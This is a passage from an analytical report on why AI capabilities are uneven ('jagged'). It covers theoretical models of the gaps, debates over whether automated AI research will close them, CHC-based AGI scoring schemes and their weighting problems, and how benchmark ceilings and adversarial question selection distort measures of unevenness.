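A model may also fail because its training never required some part of a skill. Tsiokos (2026) tested this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* on networks small enough to examine closely. In each round, the network sees a board with five slots and some numbers in them. The total in slot 1 can turn a hidden switch on, turn it off or leave it alone, and the switch sets the odds for the next board. To predict those odds, the network needs the total for slot 1 and can ignore the other four slots.

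After training, a simple statistical method could read slot 1's total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but could read the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. Learning to predict had given the network a usable grasp of addition only where its predictions depended on addition.

The predictions were also uneven. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the odds were off by about 0.25, as much as if the network had the switch reversed. Supplying the exact totals reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so poor addition explains only part of the problem. Nobody has yet shown that the same thing happens in large models.

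Language models may lack data on how people think while they work. Text records what people wrote, but much less of how they noticed a mistake or decided to change course. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this gap causes jaggedness. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could code a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would at least have checked that the puzzles worked.

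Mineault and his co-authors propose training AI on records of human thought, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. One of their main examples of an ability AI lacks is adapting to unfamiliar rules, which they illustrate with the ARC-AGI benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra achieved its record scores on ARC-AGI-3 a month after the August 2026 version of their paper, which suggests that closing at least this gap may not require brain data. Mineault and his co-authors accept that ordinary AI research might resolve jaggedness before neuroscience can help.

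An older theory is that people do best at whatever evolution rewarded in their ancestors. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, calls this the standard answer but points out that AI has steadily matched or surpassed people at several such skills, including recognising faces and producing language. Evolution may help explain why people find these skills easy, but it is a poor guide to what AI will learn last. Coey can imagine an AI that rediscovers Einstein's 1905 breakthroughs from what physicists knew in 1904 but is still worse than the best human at selling business software.

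### Gans's model of the gaps

These theories are about which tasks might be hard for AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks, more abstractly, what happens to the weak spots as AI learns more.

Gans, an economist, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and these numbers follow a random walk along the line (formally, Brownian motion). Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, while the answers to distant tasks may differ greatly.

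The AI knows the correct answers at points scattered at random, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. For any other task, it finds the nearest known point on each side and draws a straight line between their answers. If the task is at *x* and those points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

*σ*²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway across the gap. Averaged over a gap of length *L*, it is *L*/6.

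The average gap has length 1/*λ*, but a task chosen at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps cover more of the line. The gap around a random task has an average length of 2/*λ*. The average error is therefore

(1/6) × (2/*λ*) = 1/(3*λ*)

This is twice what someone would calculate from the average gap. Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge that has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing it covers 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans.

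In the model, scaling up an AI means increasing *λ*. Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, and no task gets worse, because new points can only narrow the gaps. Yet the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average length, so Gans concludes that scaling does not remove jaggedness. In the bridge example, the spans are now 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the crossing is still on the long ones.

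That result is about relative unevenness, but a milestone usually depends on a fixed human standard, which doesn't become stricter as the AI improves. If the standard is the same maximum expected error on every task, Gans's formulas give the share of tasks on which the AI still falls short, though he doesn't work out this case.

| Density of known points | The AI's average error | Share of tasks still below the human standard |
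|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Equal to the standard | 39% |
| Doubled | Half the standard | 12% |
| Four times | A quarter of the standard | 1% |
| Eight times | An eighth of the standard | 0.007% |

Three doublings take the AI from failing more than a third of tasks to failing fewer than one in 10,000. If each doubling took six months, nearly all the remaining crossing dates would fall within a year and a half. An AI can therefore stay just as jagged in Gans's sense while the milestone dates bunch together.

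The bunching depends on the assumption that known points are equally likely everywhere on the line. Gans notes that real coverage varies and that this would leave some regions persistently hard. A region with a thousandth of the usual density would need about ten extra doublings to catch up, or five years at the same pace. If office politics or laboratory tinkering are regions like that, the last crossings could come long after the rest. The model can't show whether they are, because Gans chooses the density of known points at the start.

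### The "optimization energy" account

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, published in May, try to explain why training covers some abilities so much better than others. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step affects some abilities more than others. They call an ability's share of the total effect its share of "optimization energy":

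*E*ᵢ = |∇*C*ᵢ · *g*| / Σⱼ |∇*C*ⱼ · *g*|

Here *C*ᵢ is the model's score on ability *i*, ∇*C*ᵢ is the direction of change that would raise that score fastest, and *g* is the gradient that training follows to reduce the model's overall error. In this account, jaggedness is the variance of the improvements across abilities. Unlike the index of Morris and colleagues, it involves no comparison with people.

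Shu and Wei present two main theorems. In the first, abilities improve unevenly if energy stays concentrated on a few of them. In the second, with a fixed training budget, giving more energy to one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough for training on one to help another.

The theorems rest on three assumptions:

- Scores change smoothly as training alters the model.
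- No training step makes any of the listed abilities worse, at least to a first approximation.
- Each unit of energy buys an amount of improvement that stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

These assumptions don't quite prove the first theorem. Suppose programming receives two units of energy and gains one point from each, while planning receives one unit and gains two points from it. The energy is divided unevenly, but both abilities improve by two points. The theorem does hold if every unit of energy produces the same improvement. It also holds in the extreme case where one ability gets almost no energy, since that ability will barely improve.

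The assumption that training does no harm is also doubtful. Tsiokos found that one more training step on the prediction task could introduce errors into a network that had been adding numbers perfectly. Shu and Wei discuss such interference, but separately from the main theorems.

Shu and Wei's account makes testable predictions. Uneven energy early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does. Making a model bigger while training it towards the same narrow goal should leave it uneven, and adding a training goal for a neglected ability should revive that ability. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, so for now their account is a proposal about what to investigate. If it is right, many weak abilities are neglected rather than inherently difficult, and a developer could strengthen them by redirecting effort, provided it could measure success.

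### Can automated research repair the weak spots?

Many people expect AI itself to redirect that effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how, once AI can automate AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than it has human ones. These automated researchers could find better training methods, data and model designs that make AI much more capable on the chips the company already has.

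The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a loop of AI self-improvement, which it put 2 to 10 years away, will produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. On this view, AI's current weaknesses are a poor guide to its abilities after the loop begins.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they grant that a sufficiently advanced system might improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses. They add that this might be true "by definition" of such a system. If so, the point is of little help in predicting when this would happen, because it doesn't show that automating AI research would quickly produce one.

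Toner's claim is about the years before AI surpasses people at nearly everything, if it ever does. She compares those years to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature eventually evens out, but hot and cold swirls persist for a long time. The comparison only illustrates her view, which rests on the obstacles she lists and the assumption that they will shrink at noticeably different speeds.

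If she is right, organisations that rebuild their work around uneven AI will do better than those that wait for a drop-in remote worker, and teams of people and AI will stay useful for longer. She also thinks that people who want to use AI for safety research or defence against biological attacks should work on those uses now, because the abilities they need could lag if everyone just waits for AI to improve at everything.

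Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, challenges the idea of repair more directly, arguing that AI gets good at what it can practise and that companies lack the data for practising most kinds of work. Code is unusual because the text is the work. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says his claim about the missing data is partly a guess.

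He considers three ways in which automated researchers might get round this:

- **Learning more from less data.** Reed replies that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
- **Simulating the work.** He doubts that researchers shut away in a data centre could tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. In programming, where checking is comparatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. He adds, more speculatively, that some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people make real choices.
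- **Learning on the job.** An AI that learned new work as quickly as people do wouldn't need the data in advance. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

The last reply is the least convincing. New employees regularly learn jobs they have no specific data on, so general learning ability can make up for a lot of missing practice. Reed thinks evolution gave people that ability by exposing their ancestors to varied problems. He may be right, but he doesn't show that code, games, science and the problems AI companies already see are too narrow a range to produce a similar ability in AI.

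Part of Reed's evidence has also weakened. He relies on an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, in which an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes one failure. But *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes an employee of a leading AI company who was using AI to generate around a thousand such environments. Automation can clearly make the repairs faster. It is less clear that automated checks can establish whether an environment resembles the real job, which is the harder part of Reed's objection.

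Those who expect the unevenness to be repaired have a similar gap in their argument. They explain how automated research could produce better algorithms, but they have to assume those algorithms will improve abilities for which the company has no good measure of success. The workshop report makes broad gains conditional on the absence of persistent bottlenecks, but the two sides disagree about whether there will be any.

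### What would separate the two views

In their 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan identify a useful test, which is to see how well training on games, code and simulations carries over to messy, real tasks. Narayanan believes the outside world limits the speed of AI progress because AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations. He said that strong transfer from games to open-ended work or truly convincing simulations would count against this view. He would also change his mind if a small team could build an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

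The two views also lead to different expectations about other things that people could observe.

| What to watch | If unevenness lasts | If automated research repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained mostly on code, games and simulations starts an unfamiliar office job | It needs a lot of practice in that job | It learns the job about as fast as a good new employee |
| AI takes over most AI research | Weak abilities improve mainly where companies gather data from real use | Weak abilities improve broadly, with little new outside data |
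| Benchmark scores rise in fields that are hard to check | Success in real work lags well behind | Success in real work soon follows |
| Drop-in remote workers arrive | Most firms have already reorganised around partial automation | Many firms have barely changed |

Transfer is hard for outsiders to measure because, as Cotra points out, they would need to know what a model was trained on, and companies don't publish that. A model that does well at an apparently new task may have been trained on something very similar.

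Jaggedness today can't settle the dispute either, because both sides expect it. One side predicts that the gaps will close after AI has automated AI research, but so far AI has only sped that research up, as the section on real work describes. Tests of judgment by the evaluation group METR, covered with the benchmark trends, give some evidence before then on tasks that are hard to check. But Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, one side may see a rapid improvement in programming as the start of general progress across weak areas, while the other sees another spike in a single ability.

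## Tests of separate abilities against human scores

To tell whether AI's weak abilities are catching up, researchers need tests that score each ability separately and compare the scores with human scores. Psychologists have built such tests for more than a century, and since 2025 several groups have tried to adapt them for AI systems or replace them.

### How psychologists divide human ability

Most modern intelligence tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at solving mazes, the two tasks probably draw on a common ability.

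CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which word went with which picture. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. The middle layer consists of broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16 of them, ranging from reasoning and short-term memory to smell, touch and the speed of physical movement.

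### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as a system that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They left out abilities that need a body, and they split long-term memory into storage (keeping new information) and retrieval (finding it again without making things up). The test has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

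Many of the tasks are easy for people. To earn points for storage, a system has to recall things like the name of someone it met yesterday or the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a hidden rule by being told whether each choice is right or wrong. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Two graders may therefore reach slightly different totals.

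Hendrycks and his co-authors graded OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last column below is a separate calculation that extends a straight line from each score at GPT-4's release in March 2023 through the score at GPT-5's release in August 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Year the line reaches full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
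| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **2029** |

Two models are far too few for a forecast, but the table shows how extending an average can mislead. The total appears to be on course for 2029, even though scores in three of the ten domains did not change between the two models.

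Ten of the thirty extra points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. OpenAI closed part of that gap by adding a new kind of input, which can happen quickly, but nothing similar happened for storage.

A single weakness can also lower scores in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, point out that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as text, enough to beat most people. Apparently they could do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the puzzles. Poor vision also lowered GPT-5's scores in working memory, where it had to keep track of images and spaces, and in speed, where it was slow with anything but text and numbers. Better vision might therefore push several domains over the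 human standard at about the same time.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relies on those models' scores. Newer models would surely do better in some domains. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would earn most of the reasoning points GPT-5 missed.

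A 2026 model's score for storage is much harder to guess, because it depends on what counts as memory. A model can keep a long record of earlier work in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) or look things up in a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. An employer might not care how an AI remembers a client's preferences, but if the workaround fails after a month, the AI has not met the standard for most jobs.

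### What the total hides

A system with full marks in nine domains but no ability to store new memories would score 90%, close to the maximum, yet it would remember nothing from one day's work to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, describe it as a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

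*M*(*p*) = [ (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p* ]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i*, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score, which is the capability floor. Fourati's measure averages *M*(*p*) over all *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. The 58% is an earlier figure for GPT-5's total.

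The direction of the change is reasonable, but its size depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with what is in effect a millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39%. No memory test could distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, since both describe a system that remembers practically nothing. As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of between 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. But the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and there is no particular reason they should agree.

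Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He argues that an inability to retain anything should lower a system's score more than slowness, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He suggests giving more weight to domains more central to human intelligence, based partly on how closely each is tied to *g*. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 7% for storage and 6% for speed.

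These weights make the problem worse. Storage counts for less than under equal weighting, so the system with otherwise perfect scores and no memory rises from 90% to 93%, and GPT-5 rises from 57% to about 64%. Storage gets less weight because *g* describes how people differ. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so this ability does little to explain why one person scores higher than another, even if it is indispensable.

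A high threshold is a simpler fix. Since no domain is worth more than ten points, a model scoring above 95% must get more than half marks in every domain. Khoja, who helped to write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release such a model by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but think storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. The date therefore depends largely on storage, which had shown no progress. Khoja later wrote, in a note added to his article with Hiscott, that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

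### An index that falls because the tests run out

A total cannot show whether a profile is becoming more even, which is what the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is for. With only two tests, it works out as half the gap between their *z*-scores, the distances from the human average in standard deviations:

*J* = |*z*₁ − *z*₂| / 2

The fall in the index from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro is weaker evidence of smoothing than it looks, because both tests have a maximum score. The index for a model with perfect scores can be calculated from how far each maximum is above the human average. On the AIME mathematics contest, people average 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50 standard deviations above average. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so a perfect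 score is (100 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 1.57 standard deviations above average.

| System | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Any system with perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Every model that masters both tests has an index of about 0.47, even if one can prove famous conjectures and another knows only enough to win a school contest. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the puzzles, which was already close to the limit. That score is worth 1.15, so a model with the same score and full marks in mathematics would have an index of 0.67. Most of the apparent smoothing would be complete before anyone had measured how far the model's mathematical ability exceeded the level of the contest.

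The limits also mean that a model can look smoother by getting worse at mathematics. A model that solved every puzzle but scored only 11.7 in mathematics would have an index of zero, and so would look smoother than one with perfect scores.

The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues use strong students for the AIME and a more ordinary group for the puzzles. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. Compared with them, both Gemini models would probably reach the cut-off of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. Both models would look considerably more jagged, but the index would still fall between them because Gemini 3 Pro was much better at the puzzles.

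This limits what any capped test can establish, though it doesn't count against the method. A cap above the human standard does no harm in measuring when AI will reach that standard everywhere, because only the abilities still below it matter. But a capped test can't show whether AI's abilities are becoming more even. The scores of Hendrycks and his co-authors have the same limitation. A system with full marks in all ten domains would have a perfectly flat profile, even if it were far better at mathematics than any mathematician and its memory only just earned full marks.

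### Similar shapes at different levels

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) measures several abilities at once without giving models tests designed for people. The researchers listed 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (the question does not need the ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level of it). They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, use the scales to rate questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The models' ratings for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) differed so much that the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that needed one ability often needed several others. The final set had 19,535 rated questions.

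The researchers explain the next step with a comparison to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her attempts says little unless one knows how high the bars were. Knowing that she can clear two metres is enough to predict that she will fail at three. They therefore estimated each system's level on each ability from the difficulty of the questions it got right and wrong. For every ability a question needs, they calculated

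margin = system's level − level the question demands

and assumed that the smallest margins matter most to whether the system succeeds. They checked the procedure on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered the shape of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. This shows that the method works if its assumptions are right, since the simulated systems followed the same assumptions.

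They then tested six real systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. Overall levels ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top, but the profiles were similar. All six systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding. They were mostly weak in planning, working out how to use objects, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). The average level was 5.59 for factual memory and 0.29 for object permanence.

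If that shape persisted as models improved, AI would stay as jagged as it is, and the crossing dates would move closer together only if progress sped up. The one clear exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25, almost two levels above the next-best system's 2.37. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also pulled ahead in combining information and controlling their own thinking, while systems differed much less in factual memory and language. So at least one weak ability improved faster than the strong ones, although object permanence stayed near the bottom.

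These comparisons between systems are more trustworthy than those between abilities. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another, and no people took the test. The peaks and valleys could partly reflect how the researchers wrote the scales, in which case a group of office workers might produce a similar profile. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate statistically, so a failure attributed to object permanence may be a failure of planning.

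The questions were mostly text, and the systems ran without the memory and other tools that companies often add. For example, a simple program that keeps a list of hidden objects would largely make up for poor object permanence. All six systems predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found almost no peaks or valleys in models' abilities. They tested 22 models on 820 new problems and estimated each model's ability separately for categories such as spatial and temporal reasoning. The best and worst configurations were about 3 units apart on their scale, but each model's ability usually varied by only a few tenths of a unit between categories.

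They do not conclude that the models' abilities are even, because each of their problems deliberately requires several abilities together. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter from 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which did not exist until 1963, so the letter is probably a fake. A model has to know when ZIP codes were introduced and use that fact to question whether the letter is real. When every category mixes abilities like this, one weakness lowers all the scores by a similar amount, so a flat set of category scores is weak evidence that a model's underlying abilities are even.

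### Whether human categories fit machines

The CHC categories come from studying how people differ from one another. Anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so a psychologist testing a student's calculus doesn't need to check their memory. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for that kind of memory. Categories based on human differences may not divide up the abilities of such a system in a useful way.

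Human tests are usually short, and many have appeared online, so an AI model may have seen the questions or very similar ones in training. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a model that passes a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, because the test resembles familiar puzzles. The same model might fail in an unfamiliar situation. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword the questions or use similar new ones. This helps with memorised answers but does not show that the test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

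*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) breaks this problem into steps. A score may accurately describe how a model did on a set of questions without measuring any lasting capacity, and even a real capacity may not predict performance at work. Each step needs its own evidence from AI systems, because evidence from people does not carry over. In one experiment the paper describes, language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings by behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Attitudes are probably harder to test than abilities, since professing fairness is easier than faking a correct sum, but the result is a good reason to check ability tests too.

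A list of domains from psychology still has one clear advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the domains were settled before the argument about AGI, so a developer cannot pick the ones that suit its model. The tests and weights, however, were chosen recently and specifically for AI, so a century of research on people supports the list of domains much better than it supports the figure of 57%.

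The list of abilities is also open to dispute. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the March paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different set of ten faculties. They list attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) separately, but not mathematics or reading. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. Removing speed from the other list would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. They also accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. Morris and colleagues worry that a profile with only human categories could miss a dangerous spike in an ability no person has.

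Burnell and colleagues define the human comparison more carefully than most. They want a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education to do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and access to tools. They also want the tasks kept private and checked by an outside party. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so it would get credit for some of the workarounds that Hendrycks and his co-authors distrust. However, the three profiles in their paper are hypothetical, and good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

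Those missing tests could make AI look more even than it is. Mineault and colleagues found that the benchmarks companies published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 greatly under-represented abilities such as metacognition, flexible thinking and lifelong learning. If companies mostly improve what they measure, the abilities without tests are also the most likely to be weak. A profile made from the available benchmarks would then leave out some of the weakest abilities, and a forecaster who relied on it would predict too early a date for the last ability to reach the threshold.

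### Whether a profile lasts

All these scores measure performance at one time, but a job requires it over a longer period. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems the next day in a new session. The first score would count toward the AGI total, although an employer would care at least as much about the second.

He proposes a Profile Stability Index to measure this. A tester scores a system in all ten domains, then repeats the tests after changing the conditions, for example by adding a delay, taking away a tool or using less familiar questions. The tester calculates the correlation between the original profile and each new one, then averages the correlations with a standard correction to get *r̄*. The index is

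(1 + *r̄*) / 2

A value of 1 means the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed exactly the same. A value of 0.5 is a very bad score, because it means the new pattern has no relation to the old one.

The index is a correlation, so it measures the shape of a profile but not its level, which matters for milestones. If a delay cut every score in half, the index would still be a perfect 1, even though the system might have fallen below the human standard in every domain. The rank correlation that Reynolds suggests as an additional check has the same problem. Testers would also have to report how far the scores fell.

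His Durable Learning Index is closer to what an employer needs to know. The tester teaches a system something new and checks whether the system remembers it in later sessions without outside help. This could show whether a model has begun to improve on storage, the domain where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

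## Benchmark trends across different kinds of task

Judging whether AI capabilities are becoming more even requires comparing many models over several years, and benchmarks are the only tests that have been run on enough models. But the same scores can support opposite conclusions, depending on what "more even" means.

### Spread, correlation and lag

The spread is how far apart one system's scores on different tests are at a given time. The jaggedness index is one measure of this. Correlation is measured across many models, and is high if the models that do well in one domain also do well in another. The lag is the number of months between AI reaching the human standard in one domain and in another.

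An invented case shows how the three can disagree. Suppose image reading follows exactly the same path as programming, but 12 months later. Scores in both rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*/6))

Here *m* is the number of months since the domain passed 50%.

| Months since programming passed 50% | Programming | Image reading | Gap in points | Lag |
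|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 12 months |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 12 months |
| 6 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 12 months |
| 12 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 12 months |
| 24 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 12 months |
| 36 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 12 months |

The spread would suggest that AI grew more jagged for a year and a half and then became almost perfectly smooth. The models would rank in the same order in both domains throughout, because each later model beats the earlier ones at both. Neither the spread nor the rankings would show that image reading was a year behind the whole time, and that lag is what matters for the date of a milestone that requires both domains.

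A more basic objection to measuring the spread is that subtracting a score on one test from a score on another may give a number with no clear meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The lag avoids this problem because it depends only on the dates when scores pass a fixed level, and rescaling the scores does not change those dates.

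One weakness of the lag is that nobody can calculate it until AI has reached the standard in both domains. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that where AI overtakes experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to their level or above in one to two years. For example, on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%, and leading models passed the experts within roughly a year. But these cases exclude everything AI still cannot do, so the typical delay across all tasks is longer than the typical delay in these cases, by an amount that can't be calculated from them.

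### Saturated tests and hand-picked failures

The tests in the last rows of the table are saturated, meaning the best models have almost nothing left to gain on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can use a test to compare models only while the models' scores are in the middle of the range.

This stage doesn't last long. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*, Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 35% on a subset of GPQA, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 87%. A later model could gain at most 13 points however much science it learned, so the cap could make AI look smoother, as it did with the jaggedness index. Errors in a test's answer key lower the ceiling further, because even a perfect model would lose marks. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a popular test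 of general knowledge, have such errors.

New tests cause the opposite problem, because their makers want questions that AI gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in some subject correctly. A test-maker writes 1,000 questions, discards the 900 that the model gets right and publishes the other 100. The model scores 0% on the new test, so the subject looks like a severe weakness. If the model's misses were random, it would get about 90 of the 100 right on a second attempt, which would look like rapid progress even though the model had not improved. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, used a filter of this kind.

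GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, was designed to be hard for AI. In 2023, people scored 92% on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The comparison with people shows that the AI had a real weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are, because the questions were chosen to expose one.

Hard tests are also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics, and predicts that costs will keep rising as models improve. As a result, fewer domains may have tests hard enough to be informative, and AI's measured capability profile may depend on which domains someone was willing to pay to test.

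### What one index can and cannot show

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by joining easy tests to hard ones. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. No model has to take every test. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test lets the two models be compared. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

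If one number per model predicts scores on many benchmarks, those scores have a strong common factor. The models' abilities can still be uneven across tasks. In the invented example below, both tests have a slope of 1, but mathematics has a difficulty of 0 and reading clocks has a difficulty of 5.

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 2% |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% | 5% |
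| Model with ability 3 | 95% | 12% |
| A person | 50% | 95% |

The formula reproduces all six model scores exactly. The models rank in the same order on both tests, and the common factor accounts for every difference between them. Yet all three are better than the person at mathematics and can barely do the clock test. Because they share this weakness, the method attributes it to the test by assigning the test a high difficulty. The person does not fit on the scale, since their mathematics score implies an ability of 0 and their clock score an ability of about 8. An index estimated only from AI models can rank them well and still contain no information about how jagged they are relative to people.

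Some of the common factor also comes from the passage of time. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, models from 2026 are better than models from 2023 at nearly everything because companies spent more on them and trained them better in many ways at once. To find out whether skill in one domain carries over to another, a researcher has to compare models of about the same date and size.

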